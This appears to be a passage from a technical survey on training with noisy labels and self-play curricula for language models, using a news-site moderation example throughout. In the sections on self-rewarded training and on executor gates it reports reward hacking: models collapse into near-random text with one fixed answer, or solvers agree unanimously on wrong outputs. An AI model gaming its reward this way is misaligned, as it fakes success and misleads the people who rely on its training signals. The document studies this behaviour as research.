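Pair errors were harder for MentorNet than symmetric errors, even though there were fewer of them. With 50% symmetric errors, the correct class gets half the labels and each wrong class gets under 6%. With 45% pair errors, the correct class gets 55% of the labels and a single wrong class gets the other 45%. On CIFAR-100 with pair errors, MentorNet did no better than ordinary training (31.6% against 32.0%), while co-teaching reached 34.8%. Han and colleagues point out that if pair errors exceeded 50%, nothing could be learned without further assumptions.

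Co-teaching was also sensitive to the share of labels it dropped, and a news site would have to guess the right share. On images of handwritten digits with 45% pair errors, its accuracy was 87.6% when it dropped 45% of the labels, 97.9% when it dropped about 56%, and 69.5% when it dropped 67.5%.

The two networks have the same design and labels and differ only in their random starting values. They can correct each other's accidental mistakes, but both will learn an error the moderators make consistently. The test data also had no rare classes, so the experiments could not show whether the filter discards correct labels like those on the polite threats.

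### When the learner labels its own data

In pseudo-labeling, a network trains partly on its own predictions for unlabeled cases, so it becomes its own supervisor. A confident mistake then has a low loss from the start. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied how networks overfit to their own wrong predictions, a problem known as confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. As training continues, the network becomes more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. A model that trains on the majority vote of its own answers runs a similar risk.

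Arazo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels for only 500 images and pseudo-labels for the rest. The network misclassified 52.4% of validation images. They then tried two remedies:

- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes the network less confident. It reduced the error to 32.1%.
- **A minimum of 16 correct labels per batch of 100** keeps the real labels from being swamped. An ordinary batch would contain about one. This reduced the error to 35.1%.

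Together, the two remedies reduced the error to 13.7%. With 4,000 correct labels, the error was already 11.4% without either remedy and 6.9% with both, so confirmation bias raised the error most when correct labels were scarce.

If the real labels came from moderators who always pass the local insult, the second remedy would strengthen that mistake.

### Hard examples and reducible loss

A model soon learns most of what it can from easy examples, so some methods instead train on the examples with the highest loss. Like uncertainty sampling, these methods favor hard examples, but they judge difficulty by the recorded labels, so a wrong label can make an easy example look hard. In the case of the polite comments, they would first select the 86 with the highest loss, 48 of which have wrong labels.

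Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed RHO-LOSS to separate examples that the learner has yet to learn from those it cannot learn. It first trains a second, usually smaller, model on labeled data held out from the main training set. It then ranks each example by

reducible loss = learner's loss − held-out model's loss

An example scores high if the learner gets it wrong but the held-out model, which never trained on it, gets it right. Examples that both models predict well score near zero, and so do examples with random label errors, which neither model can predict.

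The invented numbers below show how this works on the news site, and how the result depends on who labeled the held-out data.

| Comment and recorded label | Learner's loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult, "abusive" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Plain insult, "acceptable" by a slip | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Polite threat, "abusive" | 3.00 | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| Local insult, "acceptable"; same moderators labeled the held-out data | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
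| Local insult, "acceptable"; people who know the insult labeled the held-out data | 0.69 | 3.00 | −2.30 |

A rule that uses only the learner's loss can't distinguish the slip from the polite threat. RHO-LOSS can, if the held-out data contain enough polite threats for the second model to recognize them. Otherwise both models have a high loss on the threats, so the threats score near zero. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, a 2023 paper that applies the method to text, notes that the method gives low scores to outliers as well as to noisy and redundant examples.

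If the held-out labels come from the same moderators, the held-out model confidently predicts "acceptable" for the local insult. RHO-LOSS then ranks the moderators' mistaken label higher, as a useful example that the learner has yet to learn. A correct "abusive" label from a moderator who knows the insult would score −2.30 and rank at the bottom. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) explains that a larger held-out set gives a better estimate of the loss that would remain without training on an example. If the supervisor is biased, though, a larger set only gives a better estimate of the labels that supervisor would give.

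On Clothing-1M, a large set of web images with unreliable labels, Mindermann and colleagues' method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order and reached 2% higher accuracy. It saves less computation than this suggests because it also requires training the held-out model, running it once over the whole training set, and scoring many candidates for every batch (*No Train No Gain*, 2023).

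### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests use label errors that depend on the individual example, which are more realistic than random flips within a class. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) damaged CIFAR-10 images with blur, static or low contrast, had four classifiers label them, and gave each training image the label from one classifier chosen at random. For comparison, they used an existing dataset in which weak classifiers had labeled undamaged images. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven medical image datasets, three of which contain real labeling errors.

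| Training data | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 48% wrong, weak classifiers | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Photographs, 49% wrong, labels based on images with static | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Tissue images, balanced classes, 50% wrong | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| Skin lesions, unbalanced classes, 20% wrong | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| Skin lesions, unbalanced classes, 50% wrong | 55.4% | 65.7% |
| Retinal images, labels from community health workers | 46.4% | 38.3% |
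| Retinal images from Kaggle, labels revised with eye specialists' help | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Chest X-rays, labels extracted from reports | 37.1% | 35.3% |

The first two rows have almost the same error rate, but static caused many different images to be labeled "frog". That label's share rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images given it showed frogs. Islam and colleagues argue that the wrong labels were easy to fit because they suited the damaged images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in these two rows trained on the undamaged images. The concentration of errors on one class seems more important. With about 20% of labels wrong, co-teaching still beat ordinary training, by 84.3% to 78.9% on images with simulated snow.

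Ma and colleagues show how the filter discards examples of rare classes. On the skin lesion data with 20% of labels wrong, co-teaching discarded every correctly labeled example of two classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. Correctly labeled examples in those classes had higher losses than most mislabeled examples in other classes. With 50% of labels wrong, co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, but it did worse on most classes and gained mainly on the most common one.

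To check whether class imbalance was responsible, they removed tissue images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% of labels wrong, co-teaching had beaten ordinary training on every class when the classes were balanced. On the imbalanced set it still scored higher overall, 87.6% to 82.5%, but did worse on the rare classes. On the retinal images that health workers had labeled, co-teaching failed completely on two of the five grades of disease, apparently the most severe.

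An obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. Ma and colleagues made this change and two others in a related method called DISC, and accuracy on those retinal images rose from 45.2% to 57.2%. They didn't report how much of the gain came from the thresholds. On the news site, separate thresholds would do little to get polite threats selected, because polite threats would share the "abusive" class's threshold with thousands of ordinary insults.

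Small-loss selection is still used, both as a baseline and as a component of newer methods. Co-teaching and DISC performed best when Ma and colleagues averaged results over all the kinds of error they tested, but on real errors the best methods kept every example and limited how strongly the network fits any label. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) points out that dropping a fixed share of each batch assumes that every batch has the same share of errors. If a rule drops 26 labels from a batch of 128 that contains only 15 wrong ones, it loses at least 11 correct labels. The paper's method instead applies one threshold to all the batches in a pass through the data. This lets the number of dropped labels vary between batches, but it doesn't solve the problem of systematic errors that are easy to fit.

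### Filtering web text by quality

The largest curricula of this kind select training text for language models. Developers take a small collection they trust, such as Wikipedia or curated answers, and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. They then score the whole web collection and keep the pages that look most like the trusted set. The classifier acts as a supervisor that labels pages "good" or "bad". *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2025) lists GPT-3, LLaMA and PaLM among the models whose developers used such filters.

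An ideal classifier would give a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) / (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_good and *p*_web are the page's probabilities in the trusted set and on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 10% of the trusted set and 5% of the web, and worked exercises make up 1% and 0.05%. The articles score 0.67 and the exercises 0.95. A strict filter would keep the exercises and drop the articles, although articles are ten times as common in the trusted set. A kind of page that is missing from the trusted set scores zero, however good it is.

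Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered to different degrees. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with several trusted sets, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the trusted text, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The filter helped mainly by removing bad pages, not by finding pages that resembled the trusted set as a whole.

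In another experiment, they took the best-scoring 20% of the web as a new trusted set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the questions correctly. When they used that set to filter the web again, a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. Repeated selection by a fallible judge helped here, but most of these gains were measured on the same school science questions, and the filters tended to select text similar to such benchmarks. With a trusted set of mathematical pages, the strictest filter lowered the score, probably because the text it kept was too specialized.

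They also tested whether the score measures general quality. If it did, training on high-scoring pages should make a model better at predicting low-scoring ones too, because cleaner text is easier to learn from. This happened when they deliberately made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when they ranked pages by the filter's score. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

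Developers still use these filters, and they now check them by training models on the filtered text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares filters by training a billion-parameter model on the text each one keeps and averaging the model's rank over a set of benchmarks. The researchers also read the pages whose ranks changed most between filters. For Arabic, keeping only the top 10% left so little text that they had to repeat it ten times. Benchmark results don't depend on the filter's own scores, so they can show that a filter removes useful text, but only if some benchmark covers the subject it removed.

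## Curricula graded by the model's own majority vote

The web filters at the end of the last section select from pages that people wrote, whereas *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model without any outside questions or answers. One copy of the model writes math questions, and another copy answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. This majority vote is the supervisor, and it also measures how difficult the question is and determines whether the question is used in training.

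### How R-Zero works

The copy that writes questions is the challenger and the copy that answers them is the solver. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The researchers hold the solver fixed and train the challenger. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. If *p* is the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
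2. The challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the pseudo-label.
3. The solver trains on those questions. Each of its answers earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

The challenger's reward is 1 when half the answers match, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten agree.

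*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding et al., 2026) describes a question, produced by a similar system, that asks for the sum of the solutions to √(*x* + 6) = *x*. Squaring both sides gives *x*² − *x* − 6 = 0, whose roots are 3 and −2. But −2 doesn't solve the original equation, because √4 is 2, not −2, so the correct answer is 3. A solver that doesn't check the roots will add them and answer 1. The table shows what R-Zero would do with some invented votes on this question.

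| Ten answers | Pseudo-label | Challenger's reward | Enters training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten 3s | 3 (right) | 0 | no |
| seven 3s, three 1s | 3 (right) | 0.6 | yes |
| five 3s, four 1s, one 5 | 3 (right) | 1 | yes |
| five 1s, four 3s, one 5 | 1 (wrong) | 1 | yes |
| seven 1s, three 3s | 1 (wrong) | 0.6 | yes |
| ten 1s | 1 (wrong) | 0 | no |

The reward and the filter treat right and wrong labels alike. They also favor labels that another set of answers could easily change, because the challenger gets the highest reward when five of the solver's ten answers match. Suppose the solver answers 3 on 50% of attempts, 1 on 40% and 5 on 10%. In a new set of ten answers, 3 would win about 56% of the time and 1 about 30%, with ties in the rest.

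When the label is wrong, training penalizes correct answers. The solver answers each selected question five more times, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the label is 1, the correct answer is 3, and the solver answers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each answer of 1 scores (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5. The correct answer scores (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2, so the update makes the reasoning behind it less likely.

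A mistake that the solver makes 60% or 70% of the time can become more frequent this way until all ten answers agree. The filter then drops such questions, just as it drops questions the solver has mastered, and the challenger earns no reward for writing more of them. Training stops reinforcing the mistake but doesn't correct it, because the majority vote is wrong on these questions and the solver no longer trains on them.

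Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a theoretical result that the solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), where *p* is the chance of success and β is a training setting. This bound is highest at *p* = ½, which suggests that the solver has most to learn from questions it gets right half the time. In R-Zero, however, success means matching the majority vote, so when the vote is wrong, the bound measures how much of the mistake the solver has yet to learn.

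### Gains and then decline

The method worked well at first. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, over four iterations. The math score is an average over seven benchmarks with known answers. Huang and colleagues estimated how many pseudo-labels were correct by comparing them with GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each of the first three iterations. They later repeated the comparison with Gemini.

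| Iteration | Math score | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% |

The two outside models' estimates of the share of correct labels differ by up to 14 points, so the true share is uncertain, but both estimates fall steeply. One reason is that the questions got harder. The solver from the first iteration got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third, judged by GPT-4o's answers.

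The solver can still improve with many wrong labels because its majority vote is more accurate than its individual answers. On the third set, no version of the solver got more than 50.5% right, while 63% of the labels were correct. Training moves individual answers toward the vote, which helps on average as long as the vote is more accurate.

Selection contributed to the gain. When an untrained challenger wrote the questions, the math score was about 45, at least four points lower than with a trained one. The untrained run is the closest equivalent to random sampling here, so the comparison shows no sign of amplification up to the third iteration, even though the reward steers the challenger toward questions with unreliable labels. Removing the filter lowered the math score from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. Huang and colleagues think the filter helps partly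 by removing questions with very little agreement among the model's answers, which are often ambiguous or impossible to answer. Training with R-Zero before training on human-labeled problems raised the best score to 51.3, from 49.0 with those problems alone.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until about half of its labels were wrong. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose variety or reinforce its own biases.

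Keeping the challenger and the solver separate delayed the decline. When one model played both roles, its math score peaked after the first iteration. By the third iteration, its label accuracy was 33% according to Gemini, compared with 49% for separate models. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### When agreement becomes the goal

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) also uses a majority vote, but takes its questions from existing collections of math problems, without using the answers. In its method, self-rewarded training, the model answers each problem 32 times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. The vote is repeated whenever a problem comes up, so the labels change as the model learns.

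With two of the three collections, a 7-billion-parameter model reached about the same peak accuracy on separate tests as it did when trained on the true answers. The third collection, DAPO, is harder and has 17,398 problems. With DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy it achieved with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier collections also led to collapse.

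After the collapse, the model answered almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. A model that tries to solve the problems and matches its own majority answer 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that always answers "1" gets the highest possible reward, 1. In the experiment, the reward rose suddenly just as accuracy on the test problems fell. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model raises its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

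R-Zero's filter would block this particular shortcut. If the solver gave the same answer every time, all ten answers to each question would match, and no questions would enter training.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Early stopping.** They held out 1% of DAPO with its true answers and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. The peak came at almost the same step on other test sets, so this preserved most of the gain. But the true answers are evidence from outside the loop, and stopping early does not correct anything the model has already learned wrongly.
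- **Fixed labels.** The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those labels throughout. Accuracy was about as good as with changing labels, and training was much more stable. The learner could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, but any mistakes in the original votes stayed.
- **Easier questions.** They trained on the third of DAPO with the highest agreement, which requires no true answers. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data and performed about as well as a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Shafayat and colleagues describe this as a delay, and the experiment doesn't show whether a longer run would have collapsed.

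The last of these nearly reverses R-Zero's rule. Questions with high agreement usually have more reliable labels, but they include questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Training on a small set may be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues applied the method to the 30 problems of a math competition, the model soon settled on one answer to each problem and accuracy held steady. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from that problem, whether the answer is right or wrong.

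### How often the vote is wrong

Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) count voting errors more directly in *Tempo-Zero*. They trained models to answer questions about simple computer-generated videos, such as a shell game in which objects move between containers. The program that draws each video also records every event, and the correct answers come from that record. An earlier self-play system, Absolute Zero, similarly gets its answers by running code. The model answered each question eight times and trained on the program's answers. The researchers then worked out what a majority vote would have chosen for 7,420 sets of eight answers.

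| Result of the vote | Share of sets |
|---|---|
| The vote is right | 47.5% |
| At least one answer is right, but a wrong one wins | 26.3% |
| All eight answers are wrong, but they differ | 11.4% |
| All eight answers are the same wrong one | 14.8% |

Voting would have mislabeled 52.5% of the questions. Collecting more answers might correct some votes in the second row, but rarely those in the last row. The larger model had 48.2% of its labels wrong, compared with 56.8% for the smaller one.

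These figures apply to difficult video questions that the system chose partly because the model sometimes failed them, so voting may be more accurate elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues also didn't train a model on the voted labels, so the count doesn't show how much those labels would have harmed training.

A filter like R-Zero's drops questions with too much agreement, so it would keep the unanimous errors out of training, whereas a rule that picks the questions with the most agreement would select those errors first.

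Knowing the true answers also changes what happens after a unanimous error. Tempo-Zero's curriculum makes a type of task harder when the model gets about 80% of the questions right and easier when it gets only about 20% right. If all eight answers to a question are the same wrong answer, the success rate is zero and the model will get easier tasks. With voting, the agreement is 100%, as it would be if the model had mastered the task.

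### Remedies inside the loop

If the solver answers 1 every time it is given √(*x* + 6) = *x*, no rule that uses only its answers can detect the error, as in the earlier example of two worlds with the same labels. A remedy has to add something that can contradict the solver's answer, such as another model or a different way of checking.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for disagreement between three solvers, which are a Qwen model at two levels of randomness and a smaller Llama model. Each solver answers a question ten times, and the reward depends on the entropy of the three solvers' most common answers. It is 0 if all three answers match, 0.58 if two match, and 1 if all differ. The challenger gets half of this amount on top of its usual reward.

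Suppose both versions of Qwen always answer 1 and Llama always answers 3. In R-Zero, with Qwen alone, the challenger would get nothing for this question. Under the new rule it gets ⅓ because the 30 answers are split, plus half of 0.58 for the disagreement, or about 0.62. Adding a different model can therefore expose an error that one model makes every time. But the disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and the training label still comes from a majority vote, so Qwen's wrong answer could become the label. If Llama makes the same mistake, the disagreement reward is zero.

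On three sets of competition problems, the new reward raised average accuracy from 44.4% to 45.7%. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.4%. The test covered only one iteration with the new reward, so it can't show whether using several solvers prevents the later decline. The baseline was the solver from R-Zero's first iteration, and the new method added another challenger iteration, so some of the gain may come from extra training.

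**More varied questions.** R-Zero penalizes questions only if their wording resembles that of others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the challenger kept returning to the same problems in different words. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. The share of R-Zero's new questions that GPT-4o judged to repeat earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

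Their method has another model turn each question into a short program that solves it, then compares the programs to penalize questions that resemble any from earlier iterations. Repetition fell from 59% to 53%, and the math score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose through all five iterations to 52.6. R-Zero's score fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to where it started. Since both methods label questions by majority vote, this supports the idea that R-Zero's decline is due largely to repetition and not only to wrong labels.

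Greater variety doesn't reveal an error that the solver's answers share, though. The challenger may write a new kind of question that the solver consistently gets wrong, and the vote will still look unanimous. Varied questions do make training less likely to repeat the same wrong label in many forms. However, the solver also trains on some stored questions from earlier iterations, with their original labels, so an early mistake can return.

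**Stricter agreement.** Wei and colleagues keep a question only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a five-to-two split passes but a five-to-four split does not. They also apply a limit on overall agreement, like R-Zero's, and keep a record of the solver's errors. To build the record, an external language model compares an answer that lost the vote with one that won and notes where their reasoning first differs. The challenger then writes questions that test the same weakness.

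People checked the answers to 200 questions from the fifth round to measure the effect on labels. Without the record or the stricter filter, 65% of the solver's voted labels were correct. Adding the record raised this to 72%, and using both raised it to 75%. An 8-billion-parameter model's math score peaked at 72.3 in the fifth round, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero, and fell to 71.4 by the seventh. Wei and colleagues used 600 labeled questions to choose the best version of the model, so their results also depend on some outside evidence.

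Requiring a clear lead removes fragile labels but keeps errors the solver makes consistently. The record of errors can even make such an error worse. In the published example, an answer that didn't check the roots of an equation lost to one that did. The system recorded the missing check as a weakness and wrote new questions to practice it, and the solver later learned to reject −2 in √(*x* + 6) = *x*. If most answers had skipped the check, the answer without it would have won, and the system could have recorded the correct step as the error. The system considers a weakness mastered when average agreement on related questions reaches 70%, even if the solver agrees on wrong answers.

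One model can also alternate between answering questions and checking answers. This can work because checking is sometimes much easier than solving, a difference that Shafayat and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. For example, a checker that substitutes −2 into √(*x* + 6) = *x* gets 2 = −2 and will reject the answer, even if every solver accepted it. This is the only single-model remedy that could catch a unanimous error.

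However, whether this works depends on what the checker learned from. If its training rewards it for approving the majority's answers, it will learn to approve 1 as the answer to this equation. It also can't catch an error caused by a false belief that affects the model in both roles. For example, if the model believes that √4 can be −2, the substitution seems to work.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a reward model, called the judge, that also learns. This lets the system train on open-ended tasks as well, such as creative writing, where few answers would match. The judge can give a low score to an answer that the solver always gives, so it can detect an error the solver makes consistently, unless the judge makes the same error.

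To keep improving the judge without human labels, the researchers train it on pairs of answers, labeling one as better based on how the system produced them. In some pairs, the solver's answer is labeled better than the challenger's because only the solver has trained to answer well. In others, an answer that the system assembles from solutions to smaller subtasks is labeled better than one the solver writes in a single attempt. These labels don't depend on the judge's scores, but they can be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers, it agreed with 87.9% of the solver-challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask labels in the first iteration, because the solver wasn't yet good enough at the subtasks, and with 70% to 80% later.

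Performance improved through all ten iterations, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same study. But the pairs may not teach the judge to recognize a mistake that the solver and the challenger share. If both fail to reject −2, both answers in the pair are wrong, and the judge learns to prefer one wrong answer to another.

The judge also started with information from outside the loop, because Chu and colleagues used an existing reward model. When they left that judge unchanged, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on tasks with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 52.7. Training the judge in the loop as well raised the score to 54.4, so most of the gain did not depend on that training.

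## Independent checks on labels and on selection

The self-play systems in the last section could go wrong because no outside evidence contradicted the model. An independent check is evidence that doesn't come from the supervisor and doesn't share its errors, such as the output of a program, an expert's opinion or a complaint from the person who was insulted. Such evidence usually costs more than the supervisor's labels, so it matters whether a developer uses it to help choose the training cases or to label them.

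### One executor, two jobs

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used outside evidence to check both labels and selection. Its model writes short Python programs and then answers questions about them, such as what a program will output for a given input. Before the model answers, a code executor checks that the program runs without errors, avoids packages that could damage the system, and gives the same output twice. That output then helps to grade the model's answers. Training without any human-written questions raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on code and math benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems.

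Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the executor's two jobs. In their experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model plays both a proposer, which writes a Python function and an input, and a solver, which predicts the output 16 times. They varied three things:

- The gate decides which tasks enter the training pool. When it is on, it admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. When it is off, it admits everything in a readable format.
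- The solver's reward depends either on execution (1 for matching the executor's output, 0 otherwise) or on agreement (the share of the 16 answers that match this one).
- The proposer earns more the more often the solver fails. The reference answer is either the executor's output or the output that the proposer itself claims.

The table shows accuracy after training on Python and on a simpler language.

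| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | execution | executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| on | agreement | executor | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| on | agreement | own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| off | execution | executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| off | execution | own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| off | agreement | executor | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| off | agreement | own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |
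| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, using the executor to choose tasks mattered far more than using it to grade answers. When the executor chose the tasks, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself reached 0.67, close to the 0.71 it reached with execution rewards. Every run without this task selection ended near zero.

Without the gate, the two rewards failed for different reasons. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer 16 times, whether or not it was correct. Within about 200 steps, it was earning almost the full reward with almost no correct answers. Ill-defined tasks then earned more reward than sound ones, because they are the easiest to agree on. Under the execution reward, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on things like the random order in which Python stores a set, so the executor's output was a poor answer key.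 This explains why the solver stopped learning, but doesn't fully explain why its accuracy fell so far below its starting value of 0.14.

The simpler language has 15 operators, and its only output is a whole number that never varies between runs. Here the solvers with execution rewards did not collapse without the gate, but stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53. The language itself rules out ambiguous outputs, which is much of what the gate does. Solvers with agreement rewards still got worse. The test had only 150 problems, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points, which is too large to show that the gated runs, at 0.60 to 0.63, really beat the ungated run that scored 0.58.

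In the Python runs without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the executor's output. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They argue that such a proposer writes clean programs, on which the solver most easily reaches a false consensus. But the gate also admits only clean programs, and the gated runs did well. The proposer's reward may partly explain the faster collapse, since it is highest for programs whose true output the solver never predicts. The executor's output would then steer training toward programs the solver gets wrong, while the solver still supplied the labels. In the simpler language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher than the one without it (0.38 against 0.18), so the effect may not be general.

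### A leaky gate

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by admitting a fixed share of the Python programs that failed it. They used agreement rewards and the proposer's own claims throughout. Admitting 5% barely changed accuracy (0.668 instead of 0.674), but the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% admitted, but was only 0.004 with 40%.

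A broader average, which included easier and less closely related tasks, was still slightly above its starting value at 40%. A developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse. The gap between reward and accuracy gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires correct answers.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Accuracy after 500 steps was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. Oddly, the run did much worse than one that admitted 5% from the start. Results may vary a lot between runs, in which case the thresholds are only rough.

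A strict gate doesn't guarantee a steady supply of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, and learning stalled. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a separate requirement that tasks suit the solver's level. Loosening the gate didn't help, and they suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

### What the gate leaves unchecked

The gate checks that a task is well defined, meaning it has one reproducible output, but does not check the solver's answer. For example, Python rounds −7 // 2 down, so a program that prints it gives −4 every time and passes the gate. If the solver assumes Python rounds toward zero, all 16 of its answers will be −3, and each will earn the maximum under the agreement reward. Training then does nothing to correct the mistake. The gate can also pass an ill-defined task, because a program that prints one of two values at random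 has a 50% chance of printing the same value twice.

On the news site, readers write the comments, and most have a sensible label. A gate could remove comments that nobody can judge without the rest of the conversation, but it would pass a comment with the local insult, because its correct label is well defined. If people who know the insult only helped the site find more examples, the moderators would mislabel those too, so here the outside evidence has to go into the labels.

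### Questions that no program can settle

R-Zero has no executor, and its questions get worse over time. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 200 questions from each of five rounds, and the share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among the questions that R-Zero's agreement filter kept in the fifth round, only 27.6% were valid. This is probably because the filter looks for questions that split the vote, which invalid questions often do, while many valid questions produce too much agreement to pass. R-Zero's falling label accuracy may therefore be partly due to questions that have no correct answer.

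The researchers also compared two training sets of 1,273 questions each. The sets shared 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The researchers concluded that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

Documents can partly replace the executor. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a model searches for documents and writes a question based on them. The question enters training only if the solver can answer it when given those documents mixed with some unrelated ones. In *WIST* (2026), the model writes a question and its answer from a web page, and rules filter out malformed pairs. The solver then answers without seeing the page.

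These checks are weaker than running a program. A web page can be wrong, and a model that misreads it when writing the question may misread it the same way when answering. Zhu and colleagues can check more because their video system has access to the true answers. Their gate rejects a question unless exactly one answer option is correct.

### Sending the right cases to an expert

If a site can afford some expert labels, it has to decide which comments the experts see. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, consider a cheap "weak" labeler, who may be wrong about any kind of case, and an expensive "strong" one, whose labels define the right answer. On the news site, the moderators could be the weak labelers and a panel of local residents the strong ones. The method would then work like this:

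1. The panel labels a random sample. The learner keeps every classifier that these labels don't rule out.
2. The panel and the moderators both label a random sample of the comments on which the remaining classifiers disagree.
3. The site uses these pairs of labels to train a difference classifier, which predicts where the moderators and the panel will give different labels.
4. The site draws more comments. Where the remaining classifiers agree, their shared prediction becomes the label. Where they disagree, the panel labels the comment if the difference classifier predicts a difference, and the moderators label it otherwise.
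5. The learner rules out more classifiers, and the process returns to step 2 with half the target error.

If the difference classifier predicts a difference that doesn't exist, the site wastes a panel label. If it misses a real difference, a wrong label enters the training data. For example, if it misses 60% of the comments with the local insult, most labels for the insult will be wrong however many the site collects. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore first limit the share of missed differences, then minimize the number of panel labels. They prove that the learner approaches the best available classifier by the panel's standard, as long as some difference classifier can keep the misses low.

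Training the difference classifier only on disputed comments reduces the number of label pairs it needs from about *d*′/ε to about *d*′φ/ε. Here *d*′ measures the classifier's flexibility, φ is the share of comments in dispute, and ε is the target error. With *d*′ = 10, φ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, it needs about 100 pairs instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Even so, the method doesn't always save panel labels. If the moderators are unreliable mainly near the decision boundary, the panel will label almost everything in the later rounds. The method saves labels when the moderators agree with the panel on many of the close cases. They should if their only systematic error is on the local insult, because a short list of words would be enough to predict where they differ from the panel.

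A difference classifier has trouble predicting errors that follow no pattern. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the assumption that a classifier can predict where weak and strong labels differ. Its algorithm evaluates the weak labels during training and uses them as far as their quality allows, without knowing their accuracy in advance.

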